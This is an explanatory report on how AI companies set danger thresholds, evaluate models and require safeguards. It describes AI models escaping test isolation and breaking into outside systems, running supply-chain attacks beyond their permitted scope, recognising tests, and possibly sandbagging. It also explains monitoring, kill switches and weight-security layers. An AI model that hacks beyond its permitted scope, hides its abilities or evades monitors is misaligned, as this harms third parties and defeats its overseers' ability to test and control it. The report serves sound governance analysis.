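The threshold for novel weapons is better specified. Anthropic explains in notes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there are perhaps hundreds of experts of the kind it would otherwise need, and that the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. This leaves reviewers less room to disagree about the wording, but they could still disagree about the evidence because nobody can safely ask a team to build such a weapon.

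The companies also fix a baseline for some of these comparisons. Anthropic compares the novel-weapons team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, and Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI, according to Rijo. If a company instead compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every release might add only a little to the last one, and no model would ever cross the threshold.

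The three companies set different thresholds for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires progress to be "substantially" faster than historical rates, but gives no figure. Anthropic's threshold is double the usual rate. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can be met by a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, so that an advance like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If automation tripled the pace of progress, a company would be over Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's fivefold mark, and it would be unclear whether it had reached Google DeepMind's level.

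Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. The company must still judge how to measure overall capability, how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and what caused the change. If it bought far more computing power in the same year, two reviewers could agree that progress had doubled but disagree about why. Anthropic requires only that automation was plausibly a substantial cause, so doubtful cases are more likely to count as meeting the threshold.

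The thresholds also differ in when they trigger. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, so it is a lagging indicator, like bank capital. Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects. OpenAI lists two indicators for its Critical level: the speed-up, which it labels as lagging, and a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

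Google DeepMind's automation level is ambiguous, because doing the work of "any team" could mean being able to replace at least one team or every team. The company's weapons level refers to "additional expected harm", which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do. To apply this capability threshold, a reviewer has to make much the same uncertain estimate that a risk threshold requires.

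None of these thresholds fully passes the test, and two of the companies more or less say so. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Exact scores would reduce disagreement, but they could go out of date quickly or become targets. A company could instead publish a few invented borderline cases with each threshold and say how it would classify them.

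### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Companies currently choose the thresholds themselves. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves a similar analysis, and the company closely tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

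These methods have led the companies to different lists. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, while Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for further research, but Google DeepMind includes them in its weapons level.

Some of this is technical work that companies are well placed to do, such as finding out which abilities an attacker would need. But deciding how much danger the public should accept requires value judgments. According to Koessler and colleagues, these include how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty. They conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. A company earns the revenue from a release, while most people who could die in an attack have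 no say in the decision. Regulators in other dangerous industries already set such limits, sometimes after consulting the public.

AI companies have accepted parts of this argument. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that any decision to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US government standards body for frontier developers. thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that the plan would evaluate whether models are dangerous without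 settling what to do once they are.

A regulator would have to work with the same poor risk estimates as the companies, and might have less access to the models. It could set the limit in the wrong place and be slow to move it. These problems are mainly a reason to give regulators better evidence, since a company's technical knowledge does not entitle it to choose how much risk other people bear. For now, companies make that choice. For example, Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework as reliant on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

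### Training, internal use and release

A company has to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to let its staff use it for practical work, and whether to release it. A rule that covers only release comes too late to prevent theft, misuse by staff or damage by the model itself during training or internal use. Such a rule would not have applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI platform, an incident described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

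OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for those tests to measure their full ability. Any rule triggered by a test result has a gap, because the test itself can be dangerous. Some protection has to be in place before testing, based on a forecast. OpenAI had partly allowed for this in 2025 by requiring extra safeguards for models it expected to reach Critical, as well as for those that had reached it.

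OpenAI's framework ties different decisions to different capability levels. A model at High needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

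Google DeepMind's rules apply mainly to release. The company carries out its full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. If the model crosses a misuse threshold, the company requires safeguards on its use only for external deployment. If it crosses an AI research threshold, the company also requires them for high-risk internal deployment. It does not require these safeguards for further training in either case. Only the requirement to secure the model's weights also covers further development, and the company can decide that a lower security level than the recommended one is adequate.

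Anthropic deals with internal models mainly through disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, an overall assessment of its models' risks. It must include an internal model in the report if it determines that the model's risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this covers any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

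This gives outsiders information about models they might otherwise never hear of. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own determination, and staff may already be using the model by then. The requirement also excludes internal models whose only new danger is that they could help someone make weapons, although a thief or a malicious employee could misuse them.

OpenAI took a broader approach after the Hugging Face incident. In August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to extend the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation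 would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough, though OpenAI called that an aspiration.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, without live internet access. In the internal deployment stage, employees use it for practical work. In the external deployment stage, OpenAI makes it available to other people and organisations.

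The safeguards change as the model gains access. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how the model will behave. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, employees in the second stage can connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Isolation is then less effective, so the company depends more on the model's good behaviour, limits built into the surrounding system, and real-time monitoring. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

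This scheme covers the period that a release-only rule misses, and it requires a decision before each increase in access. The basis for that decision is less definite. OpenAI asks at each stage whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, and says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determination. Informed people could disagree about what is "sufficient" at least as easily as about what counts as "many hardened systems". Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but generally cannot see when it moves one from research into internal use.

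## From a test result to a finding about danger

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, but a dangerous-capability evaluation produces a score, so evaluators have to interpret it. They first infer what the model can do from its score on a proxy task, such as a set of virology questions. They then infer how much the model would help a real person, and how much harm would result from that help. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

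Social scientists often have to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as a person's risk of reoffending. They judge a measurement by its validity (how well it reflects what they want to measure) and its reliability (how consistent its results are). *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies these ideas to Anthropic's first policy. In this analysis, catastrophic risk is the hidden quantity, test results are part of the observable evidence, and the safety level that Anthropic assigns to a model is the estimate. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Any two examiners will give a model the same mark on a multiple-choice biology test, but the mark may be a poor guide to whether the model could help someone grow a virus.

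### Where the inferences fail

A score can be too low or too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that tool-use mistakes account for more than half of the failures in many tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit, improved performance on one cybersecurity test by 10 percent just by installing software packages that the standard setup lacked. On another cybersecurity test, agents found the exact answers online. The final score doesn't show these problems, so evaluators have to read the logs of what the model did.

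Even an accurate score for a model can be a bad estimate of what a person could do with it. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, and novices with AI models scored 28 percent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. The figures come from separate studies and are only roughly comparable, but novices using AI models seem to have done about half as well as the models alone.

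The step from help to harm is the hardest to study. It depends on how many people attempt an attack, whether they can get materials, and how well others detect and respond to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected harm to rise by less than help, but this is a judgment that nobody can check by experiment.

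### What low and high scores can show

Rule-out findings are based on the idea that a model that does badly on easy questions would give poor advice on weapons. This inference assumes that the attack requires the ability being tested and that the testers got the model's best performance. A high score shows only that a lack of this ability would not stop the model from helping with an attack.

For some years, companies could rely on this reasoning in biology because models scored below experts on most question sets. That changed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one.

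When a benchmark saturates, evaluators can write harder questions or give more weight to the hard ones they have. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative but that a harder set still was. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. Developers and regulators can therefore no longer get easy reassurance from these benchmarks, but they can still learn from the harder questions.

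The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the same problem with its cybersecurity tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Even under this limit, two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, which take a human up to 12 hours. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to estimate how long a task must be before the models start to fail. The limit makes comparisons between models more reliable, but the results lose some validity because they understate what the models can do.

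### The chance that a cleared model is dangerous

A false negative occurs when a test clears a model that is over the threshold. The share of cleared models that are false negatives depends on the test and on how common dangerous models are. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of models like the one under test are over the threshold. The test flags 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the models below the threshold.

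Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are over the threshold. The test flags 240 of them and misses 60. It also correctly clears 630 of the other 700. That makes 690 cleared models, of which 60 are over the threshold, or 8.7 percent. If b is the share of models over the threshold, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a cleared model is over the threshold is

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

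If weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 50 percent, the test misses 150 dangerous models instead of 60, and the chance rises to 19 percent. The table shows how other changes affect this chance.

| Case | Share over threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance a cleared model is over | Chance a flagged model is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 80% | 10% | 8.7% | 77% |
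| Weak elicitation | 30% | 50% | 10% | 19% | 68% |
| More capable generation of models | 60% | 80% | 10% | 25% | 92% |
| Lower trigger, as with a safety buffer | 30% | 95% | 30% | 3.0% | 58% |
| Saturated test | 30% | 99% | 90% | 4.1% | 32% |

In the third case, the test is as good as in the first, but a clean result is much less reassuring because more of the models are dangerous. A company that keeps the same test while its models become more capable therefore gets weaker assurance from it each year. In the last case, a flag raises the chance of danger only from 30 to 32 percent. A clean result from the same test would still be reassuring, but only 73 models in 1,000 would get one.

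Nobody knows the true values. A company could estimate the detection rate by secretly giving some models a dangerous ability and checking whether its testers find it, but the share of models over the threshold remains a matter of judgment. Kasirzadeh notes that a company might assign a model to too low a tier because it considers too narrow a range of threats, or because it tests each model alone when the danger comes from several systems working together. Repeating the same test would not correct either error.

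A test with few trials can also miss a real ability. A model with a true success rate of 6 percent would fail 50 times in a row about 4.5 percent of the time. By the usual 95 percent standard, zero successes in 50 attempts therefore excludes only success rates above roughly 6 percent. Excluding rates above 1 percent takes about 300 attempts. This matters most when failed attempts have little consequence. A hacker with a 6 percent chance per attempt, and no penalty for failing, would probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

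### How far elicitation raises scores

The fall in detection from 80 to 50 percent is hypothetical, but weak elicitation does make a large difference to scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, which was 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit for the main benchmarks. They also let models keep submitting new answers, and in some runs told them whether each answer was correct. Larger budgets substantially improved performance on several benchmarks, and newer models usually scored higher at large budgets.

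In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. In cybersecurity, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

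AISI also estimated models' time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 80 percent of attempts. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A company that tested only with the smaller budget would have underestimated these models' time horizons by a factor of about seven, even if it scored every task correctly.

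Extra tokens did not help on a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. In the cybersecurity tests, evaluators told the models when they had succeeded, and a real attacker would often know when an attack had worked. Feedback in laboratory biology is slower and less clear, so the gains seen in cybersecurity may not carry over to it.

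The study's evidence is also weaker for individual tasks than for averages. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task in each condition, and five failures rule out only success rates above about 45 percent. They also deliberately used simple techniques, so a determined user who adapted the methods to the task might do better still. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR that found that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

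These results suggest that a low score can support a rule-out finding only if the score stops rising before the budget runs out. If it is still rising, it is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough to show that a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

### How a safety buffer works

The right size for a safety buffer depends on how much the test understates the model's ability and how much models improve before the next test. Suppose a company is worried about models that can complete 28-hour hacking tasks, its tests understate time horizons by a factor of seven, and time horizons double between tests. The company must then act when a model's measured horizon reaches 28 ÷ (7 × 2) = 2 hours. If larger budgets removed the understatement, it could wait until the measured horizon reached 14 hours.

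Better elicitation and a wider buffer can therefore partly substitute for each other. A wider buffer is quicker to adopt, but it restricts more harmless models. In the table, lowering the trigger catches 45 more dangerous models per 1,000 and flags 140 more harmless ones. Kasirzadeh favours a wider buffer at the higher safety levels until evaluators have more robust tests, because a false negative would do the most damage at those levels.

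A buffer also works only if ability grows gradually enough for some test to detect it at an intermediate level. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A company with a trigger at, say, a 20 percent success rate on this test would have had no warning between a model that always failed and one that always succeeded.

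Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in this example gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The results may therefore overstate how well the models would do from outside a network. Scoring partial progress would also have revealed more than recording only success or failure. AISI does this for The Last Ones, which has 32 milestones.

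### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

Uplift trials, which compare people who have AI models with people who do not, provide the most direct evidence of how much AI helps a real person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

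Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells, 68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent, though chance could explain that difference. They also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of AI users reached the step. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

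This result does not rule out substantial help. The researchers sized the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make very large effects in mid-2025 unlikely, at least for novices on tasks like these. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted a bigger benefit than the trial found, so the result gave them a reason to lower their estimates.

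Test scores differed greatly from the laboratory trial's results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some question sets had only a few participants, and everyone knew which condition they were in, but these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain the whole difference from the laboratory trial.

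One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn through hands-on work. If this is the main barrier, better models may not remove it soon. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on a review of the trial's chat logs and notebooks by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them. The original study recorded that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the correct ones. But many asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

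The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent, compared with 12 in 56 on the original count. Participants who chose the wrong fragments might also have failed at the bench, so the true figure could be lower. Still, wrong advice from the models seems to explain part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. A company that used the 2025 trial to clear a 2026 model would be relying on a weakness that the newer model may not have.

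Trials of this kind are hard to fit into a release schedule. The one by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and, according to METR, took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to calibrate the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This would give companies some basis for saying what a given score means in a laboratory, though that could change as models and their users improve.

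### Test results and conduct outside the test

Evaluators can also compare what models do in tests with what they do elsewhere. AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the limits of a simulated security exercise. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

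Such conduct has also occurred outside simulations, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. These incidents support AISI's view that GPT-6 Astra might attempt similar attacks outside a simulation. But they do not confirm a rate anywhere near 29.2 percent, because calculating a rate would require knowing how many comparable tasks the agents had carried out. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

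The comparison is also incomplete for hacking ability. OpenAI's definition of Critical, the level it assigned to GPT-6 Astra, refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", whereas AISI has acknowledged that its earlier simulated networks were easier targets than real ones. An attacker must still get into the network, get past the model's safeguards and avoid the people defending the system. But the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only $168, so an attacker who overcame those barriers could afford to try many times.

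In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, added that testing a whole system or several agents together introduces more sources of variation. Making tests more realistic to improve their validity may therefore make them less reliable.

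### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness creates a different kind of error, because a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, reports that this model showed more signs of it than its predecessor.

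A figure like 41.1 percent counts visible signs that a model recognised a test. It does not measure how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises one, which is what evaluators need to know. A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anywhere else, so the figure is not the share of results that were wrong. A model may also recognise a test without leaving any visible sign, so the true rate of recognition may be higher.

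In a test of conduct, a model that is aware of being tested might behave better than usual because it expects to be judged, or worse if it thinks the targets are simulated and no one can get hurt. AISI called awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and the rate of attacks outside the simulation could be lower or higher than the measured rate. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a more general caveat that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

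A model may deliberately do worse on a test of ability than it could, which is often called sandbagging. Models cannot easily fake abilities they lack, so the main concern is that scores will be too low and a test will wrongly rule out a dangerous ability. Some recent results are consistent with sandbagging. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on one group of biology tasks. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected the tests and was less inclined to do well on them.

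This is a possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The evaluators used different tasks, and a model can improve in one part of biology and get worse in another. Refusals can also lower a score, although OpenAI adjusts for this by counting as successes the refusals it identifies. The evidence would be stronger if the same model did worse on comparable tasks when it recognised the test than when it did not.

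Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. This makes a sustained effort to hide an ability less likely, though a model could still hold back within a single test. But Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the field was losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they think nobody is watching.

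Underperformance is worse for a rule-out finding than ordinary error because more testing may not reduce it. Suppose a company runs two tests with independent errors, each with the 80 percent detection rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate of the starting case. Only 4 percent of dangerous models would pass both tests, and the chance that a model cleared by both is over the threshold would fall from 8.7 percent to about 2 percent. But if a model recognises both tests and holds back, the second test adds almost nothing. Similarly, the 50 failed attempts exclude a success rate above 6 percent only if the model was trying in a representative share of them.

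A rule-out finding can hold even if the model is somewhat aware that it is being tested. METR notes that many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across subjects. If a model is weak at everything related to an ability, including ordinary tasks where it has no apparent reason to hold back, a low score on the dangerous task is believable. If the model is excellent at ordinary biology but unexpectedly poor at questions about pathogens, evaluators should look for explanations other than inability before they clear it.

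### When the evidence is good enough to act on

The evidence a company needs depends on which mistake it is trying to avoid. To clear a model, it should show that further elicitation had stopped raising the score, that the logs contain no signs of broken tools or suspicious failures, and that it ran enough attempts to rule out the success rate it fears. It should also have some evidence from people or realistic settings that connects the score to the threshold. Before testing, it should write down which results would clear the model. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial, so they could not later present the better result in cell culture as the one they had been seeking.

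A company that cannot meet this standard can treat the model as if it were over the threshold. Several companies did this in 2025, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. They added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This policy puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a financial reason to test well, since it must pay for safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the danger. If a company had to act only once someone had demonstrated the danger, it would save money by testing badly.

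A safeguard that works perfectly is worth having when qL is greater than C, where q is the chance that the model is over the threshold, L is the loss to society if such a model goes without the safeguard, and C is the safeguard's full cost. If L is 100, this justifies a safeguard costing up to 8.7 for a model that the starting test has cleared, and up to 77 for one it has flagged. A company may therefore be right to put a cheap filter even on a model it has cleared, but need much stronger evidence before it stops development.

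The drawbacks include the work of building the safeguards, delays, and refusals to answer legitimate scientific questions. They grow as tests saturate. A company using the saturated test in the table would flag 927 of every 1,000 models, and 630 of those would be harmless. It would also learn less from the test. If every new model gets the finding "cannot rule out", the company needs harder tests for the next threshold to distinguish a model that might help a novice a little from one that would certainly help a great deal.

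METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed, because they take months to develop and early use helps companies reduce mistaken refusals. It would tolerate some risk between trials if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, so it cannot correct the mistake if a trial missed a danger.

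## Required safeguards and how much is enough

Once a company treats a model as over a threshold, it has to add safeguards, and someone has to decide whether they are good enough. Karnofsky's example covered users seeking weapons advice and people trying to steal the model's weights. Companies now also need safeguards against the model itself, which may take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

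### What the safeguards do

Companies usually combine several measures against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They can also restrict a risky ability to vetted customers, or limit how much one account can use the model. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would be more thorough, but Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that a company might struggle to find all the relevant training data, and that deleting it could make the model worse at ordinary biology.

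Companies guard against a model's own unwanted actions by isolating the model, training it to behave well, and monitoring it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after its models broke into Hugging Face. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

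According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI designed its system for stopping research models so that the models also stop if the system breaks down or an attacker disables it. A model needs the system's permission before it produces any output.

### A list, an outcome or a safety case

A rule can state the required safeguards as a list of measures. For example, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists sweeps for unauthorised devices and approval by more than one person for sensitive access. Lists are the easiest kind of requirement to check, because two auditors will usually agree on whether a company has taken the listed measures. But a company can take them all and still be insecure. If staff have left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal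 that copy and avoid the protections around the main one. Lists also go out of date, and a company gets no credit for finding a better method.

A rule can instead specify an outcome. In Karnofsky's example, a "determined actor would reliably fail" to get weapons advice from the model. OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk also specifies an outcome. Such a rule lets the company choose its methods and requires it to respond when someone invents a new attack. But it is much harder to check, because nobody can observe that every determined attacker would fail. The rule also has to define the attacker, since a safeguard that stops a determined amateur with a free weekend might not stop a determined team with a year.

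The third option is to require a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety-critical industries have historically used arguments of this kind. The company starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It might claim that a novice cannot get useful weapons advice from its model because classifiers block nearly all attempts, staff ban persistent attackers before they succeed, and thieves cannot get the weights. A reviewer can see that the classifiers and bans would matter little if thieves could get the weights.

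This makes the company explain why its measures should produce the outcome, while leaving it free to choose them. But only experts with access to the evidence can check the argument properly, and the company decides which dangers to discuss. The argument has also become harder to make. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) pointed out that companies' safety cases had so far rested on the models being too weak to be dangerous. Painter, METR's policy director, expected companies to need arguments based on monitoring and control instead, and they increasingly do as biology and hacking tests saturate.

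A rule can combine the three by setting an outcome and requiring both a minimum set of measures and a safety case that explains why those measures are enough.

### RAND's security levels

Security for model weights shows how hard it is to turn a required outcome into a list of safeguards. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It then estimated which of five classes of attacker could use each method, and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

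| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Protections that an ordinary technology company already has |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Well-enforced password and email security; weights kept on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
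| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Each independent layer of safeguards multiplies the difficulty of an attack. For illustration, if an attacker gets past each layer one time in five, two layers let through 1 attack in 25, four let through 1 in 625, and eight let through about 1 in 390,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off several layers, they count as a single layer, because the administrator or a thief with the administrator's password can disable them all.

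The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Suppose the weights are 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 1 megabyte per second. A thief who has defeated every other protection would still need 23 days to copy the weights, and someone might notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

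The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's definitions reflect this doubt, since an SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. Experience will not quickly show who is right, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of such state operations they knew of had never become public, and a company may not notice a theft.

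### Why the highest level takes years

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. An industry group, the SL5 Task Force, has since tried to work out what SL5 would require. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and they expect a company to need this protection mainly when it is close to fully automating AI research.

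The draft focuses on measures that a company cannot add at short notice. It calls for buildings modelled on government facilities for secret material, a network with no outside connections, and AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current chips fall short of this, and chip makers need years to develop such features. Each secure area for weights must sit within a single facility, which could rule out training a model across several distant data centres.

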